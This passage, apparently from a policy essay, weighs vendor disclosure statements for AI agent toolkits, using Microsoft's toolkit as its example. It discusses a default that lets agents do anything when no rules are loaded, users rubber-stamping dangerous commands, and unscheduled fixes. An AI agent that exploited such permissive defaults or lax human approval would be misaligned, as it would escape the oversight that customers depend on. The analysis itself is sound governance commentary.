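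One objection is that such statements move responsibility from the vendor to the customer. Most of the mitigations on Microsoft's list are tasks for whoever installs the toolkit, such as adding a content filter, managing short-lived credentials or writing checks on results. A large bank can do all this, but a company with one developer may be unable to do most of it, and the vendor can later point out that it gave a warning.

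Some of these tasks belong to the customer, because Microsoft can't know that the shop sells kettles or how large a refund it can afford. But Microsoft can decide what its software does when no rules are loaded, and is much better placed to do so than thousands of separate customers. A fair statement therefore gives each task to whoever has the knowledge and power to carry it out, and includes the vendor's tasks. If the vendor knew that most customers wouldn't manage a task, naming them as responsible for it shouldn't settle who pays.

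Another objection is that nobody reads these statements. That is plausible, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command shown directly to them, and a twelve-item web page is even easier to ignore.

The best place to state important limits is where people make decisions. For instance, Microsoft's planned dashboard warning about missing rules would help a developer who never opens the list. The shop could put one line on the screen where staff supervise the agent: "Refunds are capped at 5,000 dollars a day, but nobody checks the advice."

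The full statement can be useful even if few people read it, as long as its readers include some like Periculo, which reported the missing-rules problem, and Heil, who told other administrators what Agent 365 didn't cover. After an incident, a dated statement would also show what the vendor knew and when. That gives the vendor a reason to write it carefully, but might also give it a reason to write less, so large customers may have to insist on a full statement before they buy.

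The objection that disclaimers excuse known defects is harder to answer. The ISO/IEC guide on safety ranks information for users last, after safer design and protective devices. Describing a hazard is a poor substitute for removing it when the vendor can easily do so. The toolkit's default of allowing everything seems to be a hazard Microsoft could easily have removed, because the company already offered a strict mode that avoids it.

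Disclosing a defect before fixing it is still better than keeping quiet, because customers can protect themselves in the meantime. They could turn on strict mode as soon as they read the warning. Changing the default without notice might also have stopped agents that customers already relied on. These are good reasons to delay the fix, but not to leave the defect in place indefinitely.

A statement can make that harder by separating what the vendor hasn't fixed from what its product can't do, and by giving a date for each fix. Microsoft does some of this. It says that governing robots is outside its current plans, and it lists the work under way on most of the other gaps. As of May, though, it had given a target version only for the fix for mismatched identifiers, and not for other fixes such as the warning about missing rules.
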